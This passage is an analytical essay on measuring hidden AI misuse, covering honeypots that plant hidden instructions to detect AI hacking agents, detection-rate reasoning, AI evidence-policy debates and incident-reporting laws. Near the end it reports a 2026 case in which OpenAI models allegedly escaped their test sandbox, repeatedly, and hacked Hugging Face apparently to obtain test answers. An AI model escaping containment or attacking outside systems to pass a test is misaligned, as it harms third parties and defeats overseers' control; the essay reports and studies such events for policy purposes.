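The servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months, eight of them from potential AI agents. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a public dashboard for the same project, showed 16.6 million interactions, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been seven operators or fewer. Some of the potential agents may have been people, since Reworr and Volkov describe one visitor who obeyed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands.

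*Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, interprets the low count as a sign that the use of AI agents for mass hacking was at a very early stage. That reading is fair, because even if only one agent in a hundred had followed the hidden instructions, the 14 would imply 1,400 attempts, less than 0.01% of the total. But the result applies only to attacks on exposed servers of this kind, and the researchers warn that their decoy would miss more sophisticated attackers who pursue better-protected targets.

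A low count from this design would mean less today because, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth*, developers increasingly train models to resist hidden instructions. The researchers' own decoys make the visitor do something revealing to get what it wants. One fake service hands over passwords only after the visitor names its AI model and writes several short work documents. The researchers then compare these documents with writing samples from known models.

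In tests with 15 models, this method identified the right one about 90% of the time, mostly because agents truthfully named their model. On two of the decoys, the writing alone was enough to identify the right model in 45% to 54% of attacks, compared with 7% for guessing. The writing still provided useful clues when the researchers told agents to give a false name. But the researchers had also told the agents to attack the decoys, so the accuracy figures do not show how many real attackers the decoys would attract.

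Careful attackers may not fall for decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking program that recognised common decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included a list of clues, and 19% without the list. An operator can add such a list with almost no effort and disappear from the count.

More recent decoys have recorded much more activity. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that MadPot, Amazon's network of decoys, recorded a rise of about 800% in attempted attacks on AI systems in six months. In one attempt, an AI agent took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) adds that, within 348 milliseconds of reading what the fake server offered, the agent picked out the tool that returned cloud passwords.

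This is strong evidence that somebody is running such agents, but the 800% is harder to interpret because one busy agent can make many attempts, and the number would also rise if Amazon had set up more decoys that imitate AI software. Decoys are also most likely to catch the kind of agent that rushes through 94 actions on a server it has not checked.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers lack the empirical evidence to judge the threat from AI-run attacks, and want operators of existing decoys to start recording AI agents. They also expect attackers to spread their work across several models and platforms, so that no single observer can see enough of it.

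Decoys placed inside real networks can catch more selective attackers. A company might store a fake password that no employee would need, so anyone who tries it is probably an intruder. If a random sample of companies did this, the alarms would give a minimum estimate of the intrusion rate, much as an audit would. The estimate could be too low because some intruders, such as a spy who copied only one executive's mail, might never try the password.

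### Leaks and court files as accidental samples

A leaked archive can reveal operations whether or not anyone had detected them, so it is a rare check on the public record. Suppose an archive describes 40 operations by one group, six of which investigators had already reported. The estimated detection probability for that group would be about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 30%. That range implies that investigators missed between about two and 16 operations for every one they exposed.

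An analyst who applies this rate to other groups has to assume that groups whose files leak are typical. Those groups may well be more careless than others, in which case investigators miss a larger share of the other groups' operations. The archive may also be incomplete or exaggerated. GoLaxy's documents, for example, are partly the company's account of its own product.

Accidentally exposed files, such as those of exploit_agent's operators, come from attackers who fail to secure their own servers. Pasquini and colleagues mention another such case, where the security company Palo Alto Networks used exposed session logs to identify the AI model and agent software.

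Court files have a different bias. Prosecutors can charge only people they can identify, and they usually need to arrest them too, so the files overrepresent helpers within reach compared with officers of a foreign service. The files can still be useful when they list victims. The case against Christina Chapman involved more than 300 companies that had employed North Korean workers. If researchers could find out how many of those companies had already noticed something wrong, they would have a detection rate for that scheme. A guilty plea or a narrow charge may keep such details out of the file.

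### What can responsibly be reported

Decoys on the open internet and lists of public cases mainly capture careless actors and those who attack everyone they can find. A careful actor with a chosen target is more likely to be found through a surprise audit, a decoy inside the target's network or a leak from the actor's own organisation. Each of these still misses some careful actors, and the people best at avoiding investigators may also be best at avoiding auditors and securing their files. Bounds account for every careful actor, but the range between them may be too wide to guide a decision.

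The safest figure to publish is a minimum count of checked entries. A range is justified when evidence from outside the record, such as a survey or an audit, supports the estimated share of incidents that get reported. Each end of the range should come with the assumption that produces it, so readers can reject one assumption without discarding the rest.

Analysts who report a trend need to explain how detection changed. For Amazon's 800% increase, that would include how many decoys imitated AI systems at the start and end of the six months, and how many separate attackers made the attempts. Without these details, analysts can still report that the count rose, but they should not present the rise as growth in attacks.

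For some questions, such as how many AI-assisted intrusions state services carried out last year, the responsible answer is a minimum count, with no estimate of the total. In the example with two lists, publishing the estimate of 150 would have led readers to believe that 60 operations remained hidden, when the real number was 360.

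## When is the absence of visible harm evidence of safety?

Governments and companies often have to make decisions when no cases of some kind of AI misuse have been recorded and nobody can estimate how much goes unrecorded. The absence of recorded cases is evidence of safety only to the extent that harm would probably have been recorded if it had happened.

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a state service carried out ten AI-assisted operations last year or none, and then learns that investigators found none. If each operation had a 5% chance of detection, all ten would have escaped notice with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If there were no operations, the record was certain to be empty. The analyst's belief in the ten operations should therefore fall from 50% to:

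0.60 / (0.60 + 1) ≈ 37%

The result changes quickly as detection improves:

| Chance of detecting each operation | Chance of seeing none of the ten | Belief in the ten operations after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 47% |
| 5% | 60% | 37% |
| 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Finding nothing in a weak search does little to settle a disagreement about whether the ten operations took place. If each operation had a 5% chance of being detected, someone who was 90% sure of them would still be 84% sure, and someone who gave them a 10% chance would now give them 6%. If each had a 50% chance of being detected, both would end up below 1%.

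The absence of visible harm is also stronger evidence against many operations than against a few. If each operation has a 5% chance of being detected, there is only a 0.6% chance that a hundred operations would all go unnoticed. But the analyst could not confidently rule out 50 operations, because there is about an 8% chance that all of them would go unnoticed.

These figures assume that investigators detect or miss each operation independently. But investigators may find all or none of ten operations that use the same method on the same kind of router. If there is a 50% chance that they can recognise the method, and they would then catch all ten, the chance that they find none is 50% instead of 0.1%. Finding none then lowers the probability that the operations exist only to 33%. Further years without a detection add little evidence if investigators remain unable to recognise the method.

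### The case for a high standard of evidence

People who work on AI policy disagree about what governments should do when evidence of harm is limited. In September 2024, during a dispute over a California bill on advanced AI models, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risk. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines.

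The argument is strongest for rules that restrict what people can build or use. A legislator can suspect that spies are secretly using AI without knowing which restriction would stop them. If the legislator guesses wrong, the restriction burdens honest users and the spies carry on. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. It cites the US government's attempts to limit encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations rolled those limits back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

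Bommasani and colleagues supported government action before harm appears, through transparency requirements for advanced models, monitoring for harm after release, and an early-warning system that would include laboratory tests. They also proposed a blueprint setting out in advance how policy should respond to particular conditions, which could be dangerous capabilities or demonstrated harms. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a similar compromise in which governments and companies commit beforehand to restrictions that take effect if a model shows a specified capability.

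### The case for producing evidence first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, so a policy that relies on it will neglect some risks. One bias comes from selective disclosure. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Another bias comes from ease of measurement. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler prejudice in its word choice is harder to study.

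Casper and colleagues also point to the technology industry's influence on research. They say that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 paper had undisclosed industry affiliations. The paper later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies. A financial interest is a reason to check which evidence an argument leaves out, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

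Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document risks. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but consider it a reason to adopt process regulation now, because the documents would supply the missing evidence. Their 15 suggestions include registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting.

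Without such duties, companies have an incentive to write less down. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help an opposing lawyer. Lawyers who tell breach investigators not to write a final report are responding to the same incentive.

The proposals would work better against developers who disclose selectively than against attackers who conceal misuse. Registering a model does not reveal who runs a downloaded copy of it, and a developer cannot report an incident it never noticed. Reports on how customers use a model would come closest to exposing covert misuse, but only on services the developer can monitor. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible because it amounts to some unnecessary paperwork, but closely monitoring customers has a larger downside because it could intrude on their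 privacy.

How strong the evidence must be depends on what a measure costs and how much harm it could prevent. Suppose the ten operations, if they exist, would do $100 million of damage. A reporting duty costing $5 million or a restriction costing $40 million would each prevent half of it. If a weak search finds nothing and leaves a 37% chance that the operations exist, either measure would save about $19 million on average, so only the reporting duty is worth its cost. If a thorough search has reduced that chance to 0.1%, the expected saving is about $50,000 and neither measure is worthwhile. But if the operations would do $1 billion of damage, even the restriction would be justified after the weak search.

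### How far the two sides have converged

In later work, some of the researchers who signed the 2024 paper moved towards Casper and colleagues' position. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, count modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

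The comparison shows that a prediction can justify action before any harm occurs, but it makes AI look more predictable than it is. Physicists can calculate the energy a bomb will release, but there is no equally reliable way to predict how much damage a spy agency will do with a language model. The California report itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about a further paper by 20 scholars, Bommasani acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance". The paper asks policymakers to help produce evidence faster, for instance by encouraging companies to let outsiders test models before release and by protecting independent researchers who test them in good faith.

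Both sides therefore want governments to require or encourage more evidence, but they differ over how suspicious to be of people who ask for it. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that companies have captured AI research and are obstructing sensible policy, as tobacco companies once did. Neither side has shown how much evidence would be enough to justify a costly restriction. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts, still describes a dilemma between acting on too little evidence and waiting too long, according to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*.

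It is also hard to decide who should judge the evidence. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, develop a process modelled on the UN's climate panel. That panel uses standard terms for degrees of likelihood and records disagreement when its experts cannot reach consensus. A similar process could require experts to state how likely investigators are to notice each kind of misuse, which readers need to know to interpret an empty record. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, but he thinks the conference can manage the conflict of interest.

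### Preparing without knowing the total

Governments can reduce some harms without knowing how common they are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. Resilience is the ability of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that keeps its software patched is safer from intruders whether or not they use AI, so it doesn't need to know how many do.

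The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on the history of internet worms, programs that spread between computers and caused billions of dollars in damage. Improving software and paying people to report flaws was the defence that worked, not restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI capabilities scarce for long, because models that anyone can download trail the best commercial ones by only a few months. They concede that restrictions may help in the short run, and that earlier government action on security might have reduced the harm from worms.

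Worms are an unusually favourable example because defenders could see from the damage what they had to repair. An organisation cannot begin to recover from an intrusion it has not noticed. Governments may also be slow to pay for resilience until they see harm, so a lack of recorded harm can lead to disputes over budgets. But some of that spending would also improve the records. If schools and power companies kept better logs, investigators would be more likely to notice intruders, and a later absence of reports would be better evidence of safety.

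### Claims that no search could refute

Appeals to hidden harm become unfalsifiable if their defenders count every outcome as support. If they take a discovered attack as evidence that misuse is common, and a failure to discover one as evidence that attackers are skilled, no investigation can lower their estimate of misuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why this is a mistake in probability in his essays on reasoning, collected on the website Read the Sequences. If seeing a sign would make a claim more likely, not seeing it must make the claim less likely, even if only slightly.

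The example of the ten operations shows how the two effects balance. If each operation has a 5% chance of being detected, the analyst has a 20% chance of seeing at least one, which would raise their belief that the operations exist to 100%, and an 80% chance of seeing none, which would lower it to 37%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 50%, so no search can be certain in advance to strengthen the analyst's case whatever it finds.

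Defenders of a claim can also protect it by lowering their estimate of the chance of detection after each failed search. That may be reasonable, but the failed searches should still lower their confidence in the claim somewhat. Suppose the analyst initially thought the chance of detecting each operation was equally likely to be 5% or 50%. An empty record then lowers belief in the ten operations to 23%. The defenders are right that if the operations did take place, detection was almost certainly weak, but they can't claim the 37% that would apply if the 5% chance had been known from the start.

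People who believe AI is safe can make their view just as hard to refute. They may treat an empty record as proof of safety, then dismiss each discovered attack as an isolated case or as something the attacker could have done without AI.

Researchers in some fields seldom expect to find evidence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer uses a case from paleogeology to argue that the absence of evidence can still be useful in such fields, because it gives researchers a framework for testing the other assumptions that a hypothesis depends on. Investigators who find no intruders in a company's routers could likewise break into one, with permission, to see whether it records the intrusion. If it doesn't, their earlier failure to find intruders was very little evidence that there were none.

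### Harms too large to hide

Some harms, such as a long power cut across a city, would be obvious to everyone. The absence of reports of such harms is strong evidence that they have not happened. Anyone who claims that one happened in secret needs to explain how so many people missed it. Investigators might still fail to recognise AI's part in a harm that everyone noticed.

However, a harm can be very large without being obvious if it consists of stolen information or is spread over many victims. People may also see the damage but not its cause. Smoking killed people for decades before scientists established the link with lung cancer, and tobacco companies then disputed it. A doctor could not tell from a single patient that cigarettes were responsible.

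Even with perfect detection, the absence of past disasters is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters in the future. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI creates a 5% risk of a major disaster each year, and a 50% chance that it creates no risk. Three years without a disaster would be 86% likely even if the risk were real, so they should lower belief in the risk only from 50% to 46%.

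Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would have been 39% likely. Engineers had better evidence than this record, because they had found damaged seals in the booster rockets after earlier missions. Signs of danger that fall short of harm can be more informative than a long record without accidents.

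### Actors who were already capable

The actors best at hiding may also gain the least from AI. State services had skilled hackers, translators and propagandists before language models existed, so even if they carry out many secret operations, few may be due to AI. Suppose a service would have carried out 100 operations without AI, but carries out 105 with it and uses AI in every one. AI added five operations, so attributing all 105 to it would overstate its effect by a factor of 21.

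If AI mainly helps unskilled people cause harm, and they are more likely to be caught than skilled people, the public record may capture a larger share of the harm AI adds than of harm overall. Analysts would then be wrong to assume that the worst effects of AI are hidden.

The Knight essay gives some historical support for the objection. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download many of them. Both attackers and defenders could use these tools, and defenders often knew more about their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that language models bring real improvements but ask whether the added ability justifies extraordinary restrictions.

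The comparison is less convincing for work that people still had to do themselves when using earlier tools. A program that finds flaws does not usually also choose victims, write deceptive emails or sort stolen files. Even a state service with excellent hackers has a limited number of them. If 100 hackers can each run two operations a year and AI halves the labour per operation, they can run 400 instead of 200 without becoming more skilled. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign apparently saw some value in using Claude to save labour, though we cannot tell from the case how many of its targets it would have attacked anyway.

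AI may also enable less experienced people to do what only capable actors could do before. For example, the group that Anthropic found collecting AI-built exploits included two undergraduates. AI's uplift, meaning the difference it makes to an actor's chance of success, may not be the same for a state service as for a pair of students, so an estimate for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

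### What a claim of hidden harm needs

Anyone who wants a claim of hidden harm to influence policy should explain how the harm occurs and why it stays out of the record. They should also estimate the chance of detecting it, as a range if necessary, and say in advance what finding would make them less confident. People who cite an empty record as proof of safety should also explain where the harm would have appeared, how likely someone was to notice it, and what would change their minds.

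The claim that state services are using AI to build up stocks of zero-days does fairly well by this standard. Secret exploits keep their value, and Anthropic's logs recorded one group storing exploits that an AI system had helped it develop. A defender could base a first detection estimate on RAND's rediscovery rate of about 5.7% a year. The chance of exposing the hoarding would normally be lower, because the public can learn of a flaw without learning that anybody was keeping it secret. If a leak of a state service's recent collection contained few exploits developed with AI, the defender should become less confident in the claim. One such leak would not settle the matter for every country, but several would make the claim hard to maintain.

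The claim that AI propaganda has secretly decided a national election is harder to defend. The mechanism is plausible, since conversations with AI models have shifted political opinions in experiments. But a defender would also need to estimate how many voters the campaign reached and how much it changed their choices, and explain why surveys missed the change. An effect too small for a survey to detect might still have decided a close election. If that is the only explanation, and no other observation could count against it, the claim is a possibility to investigate but a poor basis for restricting what people may publish.

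## What happens when a law waits for observed harm?

The European Union and California require some AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will do so from January 2027. Most of these duties have a harm-based trigger, so they apply only after someone has confirmed harm, such as a death. A few have a pre-harm trigger, so they apply after a dangerous event even if no harm has followed. When detection is poor, an empty record is weak evidence of safety, but a harm-based trigger still requires no action until harm is confirmed.

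### Who has to report

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline for the first report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Depends on when the high-risk rules start |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
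| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

High-risk systems are those used in sensitive settings such as hiring or medical devices. The EU set August 2026 as the start date for most of the rules that define them, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to December 2027 at the latest for most uses. A provider does not have to file a report under Article 73 until its system legally counts as high-risk.

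The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with the Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, developers that sign it must also look for incidents in the media and in public databases, and give outsiders a way to report them. They send updates every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

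California's law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. All of these developers must report incidents, but the law sets fines, of up to $1 million per violation, only for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

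Few people will see the reports developers file. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. California exempts its reports from its public records law, though its Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027.

All four duties apply to companies that make or supply AI, so a spy who runs a downloaded model on a private machine doesn't have to report anything.

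### Which triggers need harm

| Trigger | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|
| EU: death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | Yes |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| EU: breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | The breach is enough |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | The breach is enough |
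| California: theft of, or tampering with, model weights | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
| California: loss of control of a model | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
| California: a catastrophic risk that has become real | Yes |
| California: a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | No, but it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. California added its injury condition for stolen weights late, by amending SB 53 while it was before the legislature, according to the guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

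California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude would probably not have qualified if it had happened a year later, because people approved its main steps and nobody has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. Anthropic published its account of the campaign without being legally required to.

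New York's legislature passed a broader definition of an incident in June 2025. It covered stolen weights if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred. The governor signed the bill that December in return for amendments that moved it closer to California's law. If the amended definition follows California's, a theft will be reportable in New York only after someone is injured.

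SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. The state may therefore learn of a danger that has not hurt anyone, if the developer looked for it.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. Drawing on rules in public health, finance and other fields, they wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response:

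1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. No legal exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. The incident involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control. Any of these calls for immediate escalation, with or without harm.
4. The incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case assessors judge them together.
5. The harm is of a recognised kind and scores at least 4 on a five-point scale of severity.
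6. Containing the incident requires more than one country.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. The incident was a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries.

They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

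| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate |
| AI-assisted propaganda funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| False stories planted for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
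| An AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert |
| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The ricin plot failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Requiring confirmation is reasonable for one case, but it lets an attacker keep an incident out of the system by hiding the use of AI.

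Two of the escalations, for the Grok deepfakes and the psychological harm, are open to question. Grok users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, and Gomez and colleagues say that both incidents passed the severity test once they judged many small cases together. But they also report that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, so the criteria, applied literally, would not have escalated either. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. All ten incidents were also already public, so these cases cannot show how the criteria would work on incidents that somebody is trying to hide.

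The most important finding is that when a law requires confirmed harm, neither the developer nor the people who see the harm have enough information to know that a report is due. The developer may notice that a model has helped someone design a weapon, or that an intruder has copied the model's weights, but any harm happens outside its systems. The people who later see the harm may know nothing about the model.

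Suppose intruders steal model weights ten times, and five of the thefts lead to an injury. The developers notice eight of the thefts, including four that lead to an injury, but learn of only one of those injuries. They would file eight reports under a law that requires them to report thefts, but only one under a law that waits for an injury, and that report would come too late to prevent the injury.

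### Checking the paper against the statute

Gomez and colleagues write that stolen weights count as a critical safety incident in California only if the theft causes "death, bodily injury, or property damage". In AGORA's copy of the law, the reporting duty lists only death or bodily injury. Property damage appears in a separate definition in the law's whistleblower protections, so the reporting duty is narrower than Gomez and colleagues describe. If a thief used stolen weights to empty a thousand bank accounts, that financial loss would not make the theft reportable under that trigger.

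The paper also gives 50 casualties or $1 billion as California's threshold for severity, but that threshold applies only to catastrophic risks. A single injury is enough to meet the threshold for stolen weights or a loss of control.

Gomez and colleagues are right that deception by a model is the only incident California's law requires developers to report even if no harm has occurred. Their broader criticism of the EU rules applies more to the AI Act than to the Code. The Code commits developers that sign it, but not others, to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days.

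### A rule that acts after five cases

Governments can also tie restrictions to a number of confirmed cases. Suppose a rule takes effect after the fifth confirmed AI-assisted intrusion. The average number of intrusions that must happen first is five divided by the detection probability:

| Detection probability | Average number of intrusions before the fifth confirmed case | Time needed at 100 intrusions a year |
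|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 3 months |
| 5% | 100 | 1 year |
| 1% | 500 | 5 years |

At a detection probability of 1%, there is still about a 44% chance that the rule has not taken effect after 500 intrusions. If investigators recognise AI's role in only half of the intrusions they detect, every figure in the last two columns doubles. Acting on the first confirmed case shortens the wait to five intrusions at 20% and 100 at 1%, but the group that hides better can still carry out twenty times as many intrusions before the rule takes effect.

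A government that counts cases may also misjudge whether its policy is working. In the earlier example, investigators record 200 of 1,000 low-skilled operations and two of 100 capable ones. If arrests halve the low-skilled operations while capable actors double theirs, recorded cases fall from 202 to 104. But if a capable operation does ten times the damage of a low-skilled one, total damage rises by 25%. The arrests did prevent 500 operations, but the government would be wrong to conclude that the whole problem had halved.

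Better detection can cause the opposite mistake, because the recorded count can rise while misuse falls. If a developer finds 20 of 100 cases of misuse one year and 60 of 80 the next, misuse has fallen by a fifth but the recorded number has tripled. A regulator who reacts to the count will penalise the developer for looking harder, and companies can foresee this. If two developers each have 20 serious cases a year, and one finds half of them while the other finds a tenth, a rule triggered by five recorded cases restricts only the more diligent one. California's 15-day reporting deadline likewise runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that does not look has little to report.

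The same difficulty affects a proposal by Gomez and colleagues for harms that never stop. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by any such harm would always be in effect, so the researchers suggest reacting to abnormal changes in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses. This is sensible if the measurement method stays the same and the people measured do not try to evade it, but covert attackers try to evade measurement.

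### California's suit against OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 shows how quickly authorities can respond when they know whom to hold responsible. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their isolated test environment to outside software. They reached a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to their test.

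Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI named its own models as the source five days later. On 3 August, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) announced that 15 states were demanding information from the company. California sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the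 Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion because the models' escape, though a loss of control, did not kill or injure anyone. The state said the intrusion fell short of the law's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law also has an exclusion for some tests, but it applies only to the deception trigger and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. That is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. California based its suit on unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. OpenAI had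 opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The suit was possible because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, which OpenAI could match to its own test. OpenAI is also based in San Francisco, so California could subpoena and sue it. If a foreign intelligence service had run similar agents on its own computers, Hugging Face might still have found the break-in, but the state would have had nobody to question.

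Even here, the authorities may not know everything. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that agents escaped containment more than 80 times. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If the law had required OpenAI to report every escape, the state would have had a list to check, though only of the escapes OpenAI had noticed.

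### Events that countries must always report

Public health has long had an alternative to waiting for harm to add up. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations of 2005, a country must notify the organisation of a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza, normally within 24 hours of assessing it. The rule applies even though the patient may recover and nobody else may fall ill, because a delay could be disastrous and one country cannot tell on its own where the disease has spread.

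Gomez and colleagues would treat stolen model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and a developer's loss of control in the same way. They set three conditions for such a trigger: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the dangerous event and its consequences.

The comparison fits stolen model weights best, because a developer can often confirm that someone copied a file. Dangerous assistance is harder to define. A laboratory can test a patient for smallpox, but no equivalent test shows whether an answer about a microbe really helped someone planning an attack.

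False alarms could overwhelm an authority that asked for every suspicious conversation. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations about microbes each month, and 20 of them come from people who want to build a weapon. An automated filter catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The authority would receive about 1,018 reports, and fewer than 2% would be real threats. If the provider's experts first dismissed 95% of the false alarms, 68 reports would remain and about a quarter would be real threats. An authority could investigate 68 cases, but the experts would first have to read conversations by about 1,000 innocent customers.

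A duty to notify also does not remove the motive for silence. Countries that report a disease have reason to fear that others will restrict trade and travel, and China was slow to disclose its SARS outbreak in 2003. The 2005 International Health Regulations therefore let the World Health Organization act on information from other sources and ask a government to verify it. California has taken a small step in this direction by letting the public report critical safety incidents.

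### Near misses and protected reports

Aviation investigators examine serious near misses as well as crashes, and aim to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame. Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI framework requires near-miss reports. A near miss preceded the intrusion at Hugging Face. In that separate incident, a model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, but OpenAI disclosed this only the day before it admitted the attack on Hugging Face.

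NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, so people have a reason to come forward. NASA warns that the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are useful because their descriptions can reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

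This model suits accidents at AI companies better than covert misuse. A pilot reports a near collision to get the fault repaired, but an attacker does not want to explain why an intrusion failed. The nearest equivalent is a report from a provider that stopped an attacker before any harm occurred, describing the method to others. Providers will be more willing to share such reports if regulators cannot use them as evidence of poor safeguards. However, the same protection could let a careless company escape penalties for its failures by reporting them promptly.

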